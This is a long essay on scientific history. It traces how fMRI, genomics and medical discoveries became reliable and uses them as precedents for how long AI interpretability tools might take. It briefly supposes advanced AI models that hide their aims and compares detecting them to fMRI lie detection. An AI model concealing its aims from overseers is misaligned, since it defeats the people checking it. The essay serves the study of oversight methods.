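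In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated the danger by scanning a dead salmon, an experiment they later wrote up as *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They compared scans taken during the photographs with scans taken during rest, counting a voxel as active if p was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three. This analysis showed an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. No active voxels remained after they applied either of two standard corrections, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

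Researchers knew the dead fish had no brain activity, so any activity they detected had to be a false positive. The scan exposed poor practice more than a gap in knowledge, since every major software package already included suitable corrections. Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used these corrections, but only 9 of 42 at one conference poster session did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false findings from AI models with random weights.

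### Testing the corrections themselves

Many researchers who did correct their results used a method that turned out to be faulty. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the three leading software packages on public scans of healthy people lying at rest. They made up the timing of a task that nobody had performed, drew groups of 20 or 40 people at random, and analysed each group as if the task were real. Any active region was therefore a false positive. The software was set to allow a 5% chance of one, so about 5% of the analyses should have found an active region. *Cluster failure* (2016), the journal version, covers 3 million such analyses.

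The corrections for single voxels passed this test, but cluster methods, which look for clumps of voxels too large to be due to chance, did not. The software first keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then compares the size of each clump with the sizes that noise would produce. That calculation assumed that the similarity between voxels fades quickly with distance. In real brains it fades more slowly, so noise produces larger clumps than the software calculated. With a preliminary threshold of 0.01, the chance of a false positive reached 60% in some settings. A threshold of 0.001 brought the rate much closer to 5%.

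Some researchers judged clusters by a rule of thumb instead of a calculation. They accepted any clump of ten voxels, or about 80 cubic millimetres, in which every voxel had p below 0.001. The salmon's cluster would have met this rule, which gave at least one false region in 50% to 90% of analyses with most of the software.

*Cluster failure* became famous for a number that its authors soon withdrew. They had written that their results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, which was roughly the whole literature. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols made a better estimate:

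40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The factors are the share of papers with original data and, among the papers left at each step, the shares that corrected for multiple tests, used clusters, and had a preliminary threshold of 0.01 or looser. Nichols rounded the result to 3,500. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later put the count at about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

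Even these studies aren't necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would survive a better test. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple comparisons, which may be the larger problem. The journal at first declined to publish the erratum, saying that it changed an interpretation and not a fact.

Robert Cox and colleagues, who develop one of the three packages, replied in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) that the original conclusions were "unnecessarily alarmist", because they focused on the worst settings and typical ones did much better. The criticism of the emphasis is fair, but users had expected a false positive rate of 5% and could not know which settings would provide it. All three packages now support permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times to measure directly how large a clump chance can produce. The field's most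 popular statistical tools went without a large test on real data for more than twenty years, though researchers could have run Eklund's experiment much earlier if they had shared their scans.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even with correct software, researchers must make many choices, such as how much to smooth the images and how to correct for head movement. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues measured the effect of these choices in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). They scanned 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles, and gave the same data to 70 teams. Each team had up to 100 days to report whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the data the same way.

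For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported activity, and for three others only about 6% did, so the teams largely agreed on these four. For the other five, between 21% and 37% reported activity. On average, one team in five disagreed with the majority, compared with one in two if the teams had split evenly. The organisers also let researchers bet on the results. Those who had not analysed the data expected, on average, that 69% of teams would report activity for a given hypothesis, and those who had analysed it expected 60%. The actual average was under a third.

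The disagreement looks smaller when one compares the full brain maps, before any threshold is applied. Many teams' maps were strongly correlated even when their answers differed, and combining the maps gave a significant consensus for most of the hypotheses. *Go Figure* (2025) argues from the same data that much of the apparent conflict comes from hiding everything below the threshold, so that a region just below it in one team's map seems to be missing. This is a good reason for scientists to publish full maps. Full maps help less when a surgeon must decide whether to operate or a company must decide whether to release a model, because they still have to set a threshold for acting.

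### Brains, personalities and small samples

Another group of studies correlated brain activity with differences between people, for example in personality. Correlations above 0.8 were common enough that in 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues asked whether they were even possible. Random error in two measurements weakens the correlation between them, so that on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

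where reliability is the correlation a measure has with itself on repetition. Vul's group took 0.8 as a typical reliability for a personality questionnaire and 0.7 for fMRI. Even a perfect relationship would then give an observed correlation of about 0.75.

They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how the results had been calculated. More than half had computed a correlation for every voxel, selected the voxels where it was high, and reported the average for only those voxels. As Bennett and colleagues explain, this favours voxels in which noise happens to raise the correlation. With 16 volunteers, for example, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.74 to reach a p value of 0.001, so the average of the voxels that pass will be at least that high even if the data are pure noise. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels with one set of data and measuring the correlation in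 another, for the same reason that crystallographers hold back some of their spots.

Thirteen years later, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured how strong such relationships are. They combined three large collections of scans, from about 50,000 people in all, and related features of the brain to measures such as cognitive ability and symptoms of mental illness. In the collection they examined most closely, half of the correlations were smaller than 0.01, and only 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest that held up in a separate sample was 0.16, which accounts for about 2.6% of the variation between people.

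The typical brain-imaging study had about 25 participants. At that size, chance can move a correlation by 0.5 in either direction, so two laboratories can reach opposite conclusions. Marek and colleagues drew many smaller samples from their data to see how often a significant result would recur in a second sample of the same size. In samples of fewer than 500 people, significant results recurred about 5% of the time, compared with 25% in samples of nearly 2,000.

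Stricter thresholds, which fix the salmon problem, make this one worse unless samples also grow, because a relationship in a small sample can pass only if chance has exaggerated it. To have an 80% chance of detecting one of the stronger relationships, a researcher needs about 2,200 people without a correction for multiple tests and 9,500 with one. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, so scanning 9,500 people for an hour each would cost about $9.5 million.

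Other researchers consider this too pessimistic. *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023) argues that methods which combine signals from many brain regions can work with fewer people. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways to improve replicability through study design. Marek and colleagues also exempt studies that compare the same person's brain under different conditions, where effects are much larger. These include the kind of scan that surgeons use.

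### From an active region back to a thought

Even a real and repeatable activation may not reveal what a person is thinking. An experimenter who gives volunteers a language task and finds activity in a region has learned that the task engages the region. It is tempting to reason backwards and conclude, from activity in the region, that someone is using language. Russell Poldrack named this reverse inference in 2006. How far it can be trusted depends on what else activates the region:

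P(language | active) = P(active | language) × P(language) / P(active)

Poldrack used a database of published experiments to test how reliably activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with speech, indicates that a task involves language. The area was active in about 19% of comparisons involving language and about 8% of the others. If a task is equally likely to involve language or not, activity in Broca's area raises the probability that it does from 50% to only 69%. Few brain regions serve a single mental function, so claims that a scan has revealed fear, love or deceit have the same weakness.

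### The operating theatre and the courtroom

Before removing a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures, a surgeon wants to know which nearby tissue the patient needs for moving or speaking. The patient taps their fingers or thinks of words in the scanner, and the active regions appear on an image of their brain. The surgeon can check this map by opening the skull and stimulating the brain's surface with a weak current, which makes a finger twitch or interrupts speech. Clifford Jack and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published such a comparison in 1994. For language, doctors can also use the older Wada test, in which they put one half of the brain to sleep with a drug and ask the patient to speak.

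In 2007 the American Medical Association introduced billing codes for clinical fMRI, so that hospitals could charge for it as a regular service. Ten years later the American Academy of Neurology cautiously advised that fMRI could replace the Wada test for some epilepsy patients. Judging by these signs, mapping before surgery reached step 4 about fifteen years after the first human studies. A region that shows no activity during one task may still be essential for another, so surgeons often stimulate it before they cut.

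Lie detection by fMRI began in 2001, when Sean Spence and colleagues scanned volunteers who were lying on instruction. Companies were soon selling the service. The test that reached a federal appeals court was given to Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who ran two companies that billed the US government for psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of deliberately charging for more expensive treatment than patients had received. Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold fMRI lie detection, scanned Semrau at the defence's request.

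As Judge Stranch (2012) recounts in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Semrau had two scans on 30 December 2009, each on a different set of charges. Laken concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive" in the first and "being deceptive" in the second. Laken attributed the second result to fatigue, repeated the test two weeks later with shorter questions, and found Semrau truthful.

Laken reported that laboratory studies had detected lies with an accuracy of 86% to 97%, though one of his own later studies got 71%. The subjects had typically pretended to steal an object such as a ring or watch, and stood to win a little money if their lie went undetected. They were 18 to 50 years old, whereas Semrau was 63 and facing prison. Laken also admitted that the method had "a huge false positive problem". It labelled 60% to 70% of truthful people as liars, and in one study it correctly classified only 6% of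 truthful subjects.

The court of appeals upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the evidence. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* notes that the method met two of the usual legal criteria, testability and peer-reviewed publication, but failed on error rates and general acceptance. Nobody knew how often it was wrong outside the laboratory, and Stranch doubted anyone could find out, since only Semrau knew whether he had been lying. The court was also troubled by the third scan, because the same excuse would justify testing anyone until a clean result appeared. A liar with a 10% chance of passing each scan would have a 27% chance of passing at least one of three, assuming the scans were independent.

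Semrau wanted the jury to take the scan as assurance that he was telling the truth, although nobody knew how often real liars pass. *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012), a post on Stanford's law school blog, called excluding the lie-detection evidence the right decision given what was then known. The surgeon's question is easier in almost every respect. The patient wants the test to work, the surgeon infers a location from a known task rather than inferring a thought from brain activity, and applying a small current to the brain can show within minutes whether the map is right.

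### Two timetables for one scanner

| Step | Anatomical MRI | Functional MRI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First demonstration | 1973 | 1990 (rats), 1992 (people) |
| 2. Routine replication | About 1980 | Mid-1990s for simple tasks; still uncertain for personality |
| 3. Measured errors and shared standards | By 1990 for one cancer | From 2016 for group studies |
| 4. Acceptance | 1984 (US approval) | About 2007 for mapping before surgery; not reached for lie detection |

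The hard part of fMRI was interpreting the signal, and a model's activations need interpreting too, even though AI companies have cleaner data than any scanner provides, with no noise from breathing or blood vessels. Amodei's phrase "MRI for AI" brings to mind the faster timetable of anatomical MRI.

Whether the second timetable is the better guide depends on the question. Researchers who claim that a feature makes a model mention a bridge can strengthen the feature and watch the output, much as a surgeon stimulates the brain and watches a finger. For such claims, even the fifteen years that surgical mapping took may be too long an estimate, since changing a feature is far easier than opening a skull. The question of whether a model is hiding its aims is closer to the one in Semrau's case. For that question, the precedent gives only a minimum of 25 years, because the first experiments took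 place in 2001 and the error rate outside the laboratory is still unknown.

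## Genomics: reading DNA became reliable long before explaining disease did

DNA stores a cell's instructions as a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Researchers had a practical way to read these strings by 1977, and by 2003 they had read most of the three billion letters in a human genome. Finding out which letters cause disease has taken much longer and is far from finished. An AI company can already record every activation in its model, much as researchers can read DNA, so the slow work of explaining disease is the closer precedent for interpretability.

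### From a virus to a clinical machine

Frederick Sanger's method reads DNA by interrupting its copying. A chemist mixes the DNA with an enzyme that copies it, a supply of ordinary letters, and a few altered letters that end the copy wherever the enzyme uses one. With an altered A, for example, the copies end at the different positions where A occurs. The chemist does the same for C, G and T, then sorts all the copies by length. If the copies ending in A are two and five letters long, and those ending in C, G and T are one, three and four letters long respectively, the sequence is CAGTA.

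Sanger, Nicklen and Coulson, in *DNA sequencing with chain-terminating inhibitors*, applied the method to a virus that infects bacteria. It remained the mainstay of sequencing for three decades, according to Adewale (2020), in *Will long-read sequencing technologies replace short-read sequencing technologies*. Error rates followed in 1998, when Phil Green's group at the University of Washington published a program called phred, which gives each letter a score

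Q = −10 log₁₀ P

where P is the estimated probability that the letter is wrong. A score of 30 means one chance in a thousand. The group could check these estimates against DNA whose sequence was already known.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, says that many scientists doubted it could succeed, and that Congress expected it to cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. It met its goals in April 2003 for $2.7 billion, though researchers did not read the last 8% of the genome until 2022. Few large projects finish early, but this one had an unusual advantage because its scientists already had a working method and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper.

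Reading a genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and costs around $500 now, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The steepest fall began in 2008, with machines that read millions of fragments at once. ESMO's *FDA Authorised First Next Generation Sequencer* reports that by 2013 a genome could be read in about 24 hours for less than $5,000.

In November 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one of these machines for clinical use. Its maker, Illumina, had tested it against a public reference sequence, according to NHGRI's *FDA clears next-generation sequencer for routine medical care*. Clinics were already using variants of Sanger's method, so sequencing itself had been accepted earlier. The authorisation covered the accuracy of the sequence but not its medical meaning. The heads of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health wrote at the time that new genomic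 findings still needed validation before doctors used them, ESMO notes.

### Eighteen genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression. In the 1990s researchers could not afford to search the whole genome, so they chose a candidate gene that they had some biological reason to suspect and checked whether one version of it was more common in people with depression. They often chose the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with a short version of this gene. Their paper has more than 8,000 citations.

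By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a search turned up more than 1,500 papers on genetic associations with depression. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups agreed with each other.

In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues tested the 18 candidate genes that had each featured in at least ten studies of depression. They registered their analysis plan in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants usually studied affected depression, either alone or in combination with trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

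The measurements of depression in these data were good enough to detect a known cause, childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by about 66%. Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies miss real effects because they measure depression crudely, often by questionnaire. Border's group also simulated much worse data. Even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, their samples would almost certainly have revealed effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to detect.

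The early studies were far too small. The variant with the strongest statistical evidence at the time, found in a search of the whole genome, changes the odds of depression by only 4.4%. A study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The median study of gene-environment interactions in 2000–2009 had 345. A sample that size would detect the variant about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance alone.

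Selective publication then made the evidence look strong. In that decade, 96% of new findings on genes and environments were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), Keller said that depression is heritable but "influenced by many many variants", each with a minuscule effect. Researchers had respectable biological reasons for choosing the 18 genes, but the field still produced false positives for 25 years. An interpretability researcher who picks a feature because its label sounds relevant to deception runs a similar risk.

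### One chance in twenty million

Researchers replaced the candidate approach with the genome-wide association study, which tests common variants across the whole genome and has no favourites. This needs a much stricter threshold, for the same reason as in brain imaging. The number of tests is smaller than the number of variants, because people inherit neighbouring variants together and testing one partly tests the others. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives the usual estimate, which is that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 letters amounts to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. For the whole genome,

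3,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 6,000 stretches

6,000 × 150 = 900,000, or about one million tests

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

The last figure is one in twenty million. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits the threshold to Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas and describes it as widely adopted. The number of independent tests depends on the people and variants in a study, so some researchers calculate their own threshold. For example, *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* counted 431,896 independent tests among 7.5 million variants and used a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

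A stricter threshold requires more people. Detecting the depression variant required 34,100 people at a threshold of 0.05, and the standard formula gives about 172,000 at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Geneticists could reach such numbers only by pooling their data. The study that found this variant combined data from 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without.

Border's group checked the 16 strongest results from such a study in a separate sample, and three replicated. The second sample was too small to detect most of these effects reliably, so the group expected only two to seven to replicate. The results therefore held up about as often as expected, unlike those for the candidate genes.

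Recent studies have linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*. Most of these links don't show what the genetic variants do in the body. Interpretability has a similar gap between finding features in a model and using them.

### What a clinic can conclude from a rare variant

Some diseases have a much simpler genetic cause. In 1989 researchers traced most cases of cystic fibrosis to the loss of three letters from one gene. The FDA's 2013 authorisation included a test for 139 variants in people with or at risk of the disease. But a clinic that reads a patient's whole genome finds far more variants than anyone has studied. *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation* reports that each person has 3.5 million differences from the reference sequence, of which about 600,000 are rare or new.

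By the early 2010s, clinics had misclassified enough variants that two American professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), issued stricter standards in 2015. The standards sort variants into five grades: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. As *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* explains, "likely" means more than 90% certain, a figure the standards committee called arbitrary but thought high enough for doctors to act on.

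A laboratory grades a variant by checking 28 criteria, each of which counts as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong evidence. Suppose a variant is absent from databases of the general population and lies in a part of the protein known to be important, which gives two pieces of moderate evidence. Software also predicts that the change is harmful, which is one piece of supporting evidence. The variant is still of uncertain significance, because the rules require two supporting pieces alongside two moderate ones. If similar changes in the same gene often cause disease and are rarely harmless, that is the second supporting piece, and the variant becomes likely pathogenic.

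Many variants never get that far. If only one family carries a variant, no sample will be large enough to show whether carriers fall ill more often than other people. Laboratories can test a variant's effect on cells, but most variants haven't been tested this way, and some of the evidence conflicts. Many of the rules don't apply as written outside the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, according to *Recommendations for clinical interpretation of variants found in non-coding regions*.

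In one survey, 62 of 65 laboratories used the five grades, but only 36% applied the criteria exactly as written. Even so, a doctor who reads "likely pathogenic" knows roughly how confident the laboratory is claiming to be, and later evidence can show whether the claim was right. The "uncertain significance" grade helps prevent laboratories from reporting a variant as harmless just because they lack evidence that it causes disease. Developers using interpretability for assurance would need a similar grade for features that nobody understands.

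### Cancer trials at Duke University

Genes also vary in how active they are, and a device called a microarray can measure the activity of thousands of them in one sample. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to use such measurements to choose cancer drugs. They took the cells most sensitive and most resistant to a drug from a standard collection of lab-grown cancer cells, and found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. A computer model then used the activity of these genes, called a "signature", to predict whether a patient's tumour would respond to the drug. A later paper suggested that choosing treatments this way could have raised response rates in one group of patients from 44% to 70%.

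Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it. Baggerly and Coombes could not reproduce the results. After months of correspondence with Duke, they published their concerns in 2007, and Potti and Nevins replied that the method was "reproducible and robust". *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes how the two statisticians reconstructed what the Duke group had done, partly by matching columns of unlabelled numbers to public data.

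| Drug | What Baggerly and Coombes found |
|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | Sensitive and resistant cells had swapped labels. Only 84 of 122 test samples were distinct, and some appeared as both sensitive and resistant. |
| Cisplatin | The gene list was off by one row, so it named the wrong genes. It also included four genes that the software had not selected. |
| Pemetrexed | The gene list was off by one row, and the labels were swapped. |
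| Cyclophosphamide | The reported accuracy score was 0.943. Their closest reconstruction scored 0.348. |
| Temozolomide | The published figure was the one for cisplatin. |

The accuracy score is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who responded to the drug has a higher prediction than one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The high score for cyclophosphamide should have raised suspicion in any case, because the drug becomes active only after the body processes it. Tests on cells in a dish therefore could not show which cells were sensitive.

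The most instructive of these errors is the four extra genes for cisplatin. Some of them help cells repair DNA, which is one way that tumours resist cisplatin, and the Duke group had cited them as a sign that the signature made biological sense. But the software hadn't selected any of the four, and the microarrays used did not measure two of them. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

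By then the signatures were already guiding treatment. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) describes three trials that Duke opened in 2007 and 2008, one in breast cancer and two in lung cancer, which had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010. Nobody had published a test of the cisplatin signature on lung tumours before the first lung trial used it. In March 2008 Potti told the National Cancer Institute that using the pemetrexed signature to sort patients was probably "a little bit premature". At the time, another Duke trial was using it to choose patients' drugs. If the method had worked, the swapped labels could have sent patients to the wrong drug.

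Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 after the National Cancer Institute raised concerns, commissioned an external review, and restarted them in February 2010. That July, more than 30 statisticians and other scientists wrote to the institute's director to object. Duke suspended the trials again that month and then ended them. The main papers were retracted, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had included false data in his research. Duke surveyed 162 co-authors of 40 of his papers, and none had asked for a retraction before the university contacted them.

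On the four-step scale, the signatures went from a claimed demonstration to consequential decisions without any independent replication. The reviewers at Duke's cancer centre apparently relied on journals having accepted the papers, and the trials then ran outside the centre's usual supervision. The National Cancer Institute was more careful with another of the group's tests, allowing a trial to evaluate it only if the results stayed hidden and did not affect treatment. When the institute later obtained the data and code, it found the model unstable. An AI company could similarly record an interpretability tool's results for a year or two before letting them influence a release.

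The Institute of Medicine recommended a fixed order of work. Researchers should:

- confirm a test on samples that played no part in developing it, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes;
- make the data, code and exact procedure available to outsiders;
- lock the whole procedure, so that nobody changes it after seeing how it performs;
- validate the locked test in a certified clinical laboratory, and discuss it with the FDA, before it guides treatment in a trial.

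These rules transfer to interpretability fairly easily, except for the lock. An interpretability tool may need retraining for each new model, and its previous error rate might then no longer apply.

### Counting chromosomes in a mother's blood

In 1997 Dennis Lo and colleagues reported that the blood of women pregnant with boys contained fragments of DNA from the Y chromosome, which women don't normally have. The fragments had to come from the pregnancy, and later work traced them mainly to the placenta. DNA from the pregnancy makes up about a tenth of the loose DNA in the mother's blood. The discovery suggested a way to test for Down syndrome, which results from an extra copy of chromosome 21, without taking cells from the womb.

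Most of the fragments come from the mother, so the test must detect a small excess. If a tenth of the DNA comes from a fetus with three copies of chromosome 21, the average number of copies in the mixture is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1

which is 5% more than the usual 2. Suppose that a laboratory would normally count 100 fragments from chromosome 21. It will count about 105 if the fetus has Down syndrome, but chance alone moves the count by about √100, or 10, so the difference is invisible. If the usual count is 10,000, the expected excess is 500 and the chance variation only about 100. Lo (2012), in *Non-invasive prenatal diagnosis by massively parallel sequencing of maternal plasma DNA*, dates the proof that counting would work to 2007. The new sequencing machines made counts of this size practical, and researchers used them to detect Down syndrome in 2008.

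Companies in China and the United States launched the first cell-free DNA prenatal tests in 2011. By 2013 laboratories were probably performing more than 500,000 a year in the United States alone, according to *Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing Using Cell Free DNA in Maternal Plasma*.

Researchers could move this quickly because scientists had already linked the extra chromosome to Down syndrome in 1959, so a laboratory only had to detect it. Doctors could also check the result independently. They could take fetal cells with a needle or a thin tube and look at the chromosomes directly, or, if the mother declined, find out after the birth. These older procedures carry a risk of miscarriage, which *Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing* puts at under 1%, so women had a reason to want the new test. Researchers could measure the new test's errors by comparing it with the results from women who had the procedures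 anyway.

The blood test is also a rare example of assurance use, because a woman with a clean result can skip the riskier procedure. Down syndrome affects about one newborn in 700. Suppose a test misses 1% of affected pregnancies and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. Among 70,000 pregnancies, 100 are affected, and the test detects 99 of them and gives about 70 false alarms. An alarm therefore needs confirmation, but a clean result leaves a risk of only about one in 70,000. That risk is so low largely because the condition is rare. Nobody knows what share of advanced AI models have hidden aims, so a developer could not do the same calculation even with an equally accurate tool.

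### Dates for reading, explaining and counting

| Step | Reading DNA | Explaining single-gene diseases | Prenatal test for Down syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First demonstration | 1977 | 1989 (cystic fibrosis) | 1997 (fetal DNA), 2008 (Down syndrome) |
| 2. Routine replication | 1980s | 1990s | 2008–11 |
| 3. Measured errors and shared standards | 1998 | 2015 for shared grades; error rates only partly known | About 2011–12 |
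| 4. Acceptance | By 2013 | By 2013 for well-studied variants; not reached for most rare ones | 2011 |

A column for depression would have fewer entries. Researchers found the first variants reliably linked to depression in the mid-2010s, more than twenty years after the first candidate-gene studies, and doctors still don't diagnose it from DNA.

The prenatal test came 14 years after the discovery of fetal DNA, but only three years after researchers first detected Down syndrome by sequencing. Neither figure includes the three decades that other researchers had spent making sequencing cheap enough for counting millions of fragments.

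## Larger samples of discoveries, and a method that never became reliable

A forecaster who takes dates only from famous successes such as crystallography, MRI and genome sequencing falls into survivorship bias. The size of the error follows from

P(in use by year t) = P(ever in use) × P(in use by year t, if ever in use)

Successful methods provide evidence only about the last term. If they typically take 17 years, a forecaster who ignores the failures will give a new method a 50% chance of being in use after 17 years. If only one method in ten ever succeeds, the right figure is 5%. Estimating what fraction succeed requires choosing a set of discoveries without regard to how they turned out, and then following them.

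### What became of 101 promising findings

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this for medicine in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They searched six major basic science journals for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked how far each finding had progressed about two decades later.

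| Stage reached by October 2002 | Findings, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| A published randomised trial | 27 |
| A randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| A licence for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

A few of the 96 findings without a licence might still have succeeded after 2002. But findings that had not led to a published study in humans within 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to do so. The long-run success rate is therefore probably not far above 5%.

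The 5% rate is too pessimistic for interpretability as a whole. A treatment has to be safe inside a human body, and trials are slow and expensive, while a researcher can test an interpretability tool on a model in an afternoon. Each medical finding was also much narrower than a field. Interpretability researchers have several techniques and may need only one or two to work, so 5% is a better guide to the prospects of a single promising technique. Company involvement may also help. Medical findings with an author from industry reached clinical experiments about eight times as fast, though companies may simply have backed the findings most likely to work.

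### How long the successes took

In 2008 the same group traced 32 prominent treatments back to the earliest publication or patent describing each one. Each treatment had been claimed, between 1990 and 2004, to be effective in at least one study with 1,000 or more citations. The median time from first description to the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases took between 14 and 44 years.

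The 24-year figure includes treatments that later research wholly or partly contradicted, though people sometimes quote it as the time a successful treatment takes. Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*, which quotes the paper at length, gives separate medians of about 17 years for treatments that held up and 44 for those that did not. The long delays came partly from old substances such as vitamin E, which had been available for decades before anyone claimed large benefits for them. For treatments that worked, 17 years is the better figure, with a range from 4 to 50.

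*The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the study, points out that the 1,000-citation rule leaves out bone marrow transplants, the antibody drugs used against cancer, and every genetic test. The rule probably also favours treatments for common diseases, which more researchers write about. Because the group chose treatments that had already become prominent, the study can't show how many treatments never became prominent.

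### Why 17 years keeps turning up

Health researchers often say that it takes 17 years for research to reach patients. Several groups have arrived at this number, but they measured different things, so it is less solid than their agreement suggests. In 2000 Balas and Boren got 17 years by adding up delays that other researchers had measured at separate stages between original research and its use. One stage had taken anywhere from 6 to 13 years, which could raise the total to 23. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues traced the research behind five advances in the care of newborn babies through four generations of citations. Three of the advances had taken 17 years, one 13 and one 21. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time between discovering a drug and selling it.

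Changing the starting point can change the answer far more than this. Drugs took about eight years when DiMasi counted from the first clinical tests to approval, but typically 28 years when Cockburn and Henderson counted from the research that made the drug possible, with cases ranging from 11 to 67. The choice of end point is as much of a problem. Of 23 papers that measure delays in medical research, only one measures the delay until doctors put the research into practice. The rest stop at an earlier event, such as a publication, a guideline or an approval.

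The use of a treatment also doesn't prove that it works. Doctors gave heart attack patients lidocaine preventively for 25 years without evidence that it was effective, whereas clot-dissolving drugs became a standard recommendation only six years after there was good evidence for them.

### Ten fields that set out to build a technology

Interpretability is a field with a practical goal, so other such fields may be a closer comparison than single treatments. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten of them and reported the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The fields were AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits, clean meat (grown from animal cells), atomically precise manufacturing, and a programme to reverse ageing.

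For each field, they chose an origin year, when someone first deliberately explored the technology, and the year, if any, in which the field became self-sustaining. A field was self-sustaining if it could attract money and expertise without depending on a particular small group of people or funders. They also recorded which of 29 possible factors, such as early prototypes or a prestigious advocate, were present in each year.

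They judged that eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining, after 5 (genetic circuits), 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 (clean meat) years. The other two, atomically precise manufacturing and the anti-ageing programme, were still unfinished after 31 and 40 years.

What a forecaster does with those two fields changes the average considerably:

- Leaving them out gives (5 + 16 + 16 + 17 + 19 + 26 + 26 + 63) / 8 = 188 / 8 = 23.5 years.
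- Pretending that they had just finished gives (188 + 31 + 40) / 10 = 25.9 years, which is certainly too low.
- Snodin used a standard statistical method for unfinished cases, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. With these data it amounts to assuming that both will finish in year 63, as clean meat did, and gives (188 + 63 + 63) / 10 = 31.4 years.

The median is safer than the average, because there is no meaningful average if either unfinished field never finishes. The median is 18 years for the eight finished fields and 22.5 years for all ten. The second figure won't change whether or not the two unfinished fields ever finish, because both have already taken longer than the fields in the middle of the group.

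The factors were less informative than one might hope. All eight successful fields had early prototypes and faced no serious opposition from mainstream scientists when they became self-sustaining, while the two unfinished fields had no early prototypes and did face serious opposition. But Snodin and Kinniment knew of those two fields through communities that favor very ambitious technology, so the difference may reflect how they found them. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours collecting the data on a field, mostly from Wikipedia and web searches, and the same person recorded a field's factors and decided when it had become self-sustaining. Snodin warns against treating the durations as a forecast for a typical field.

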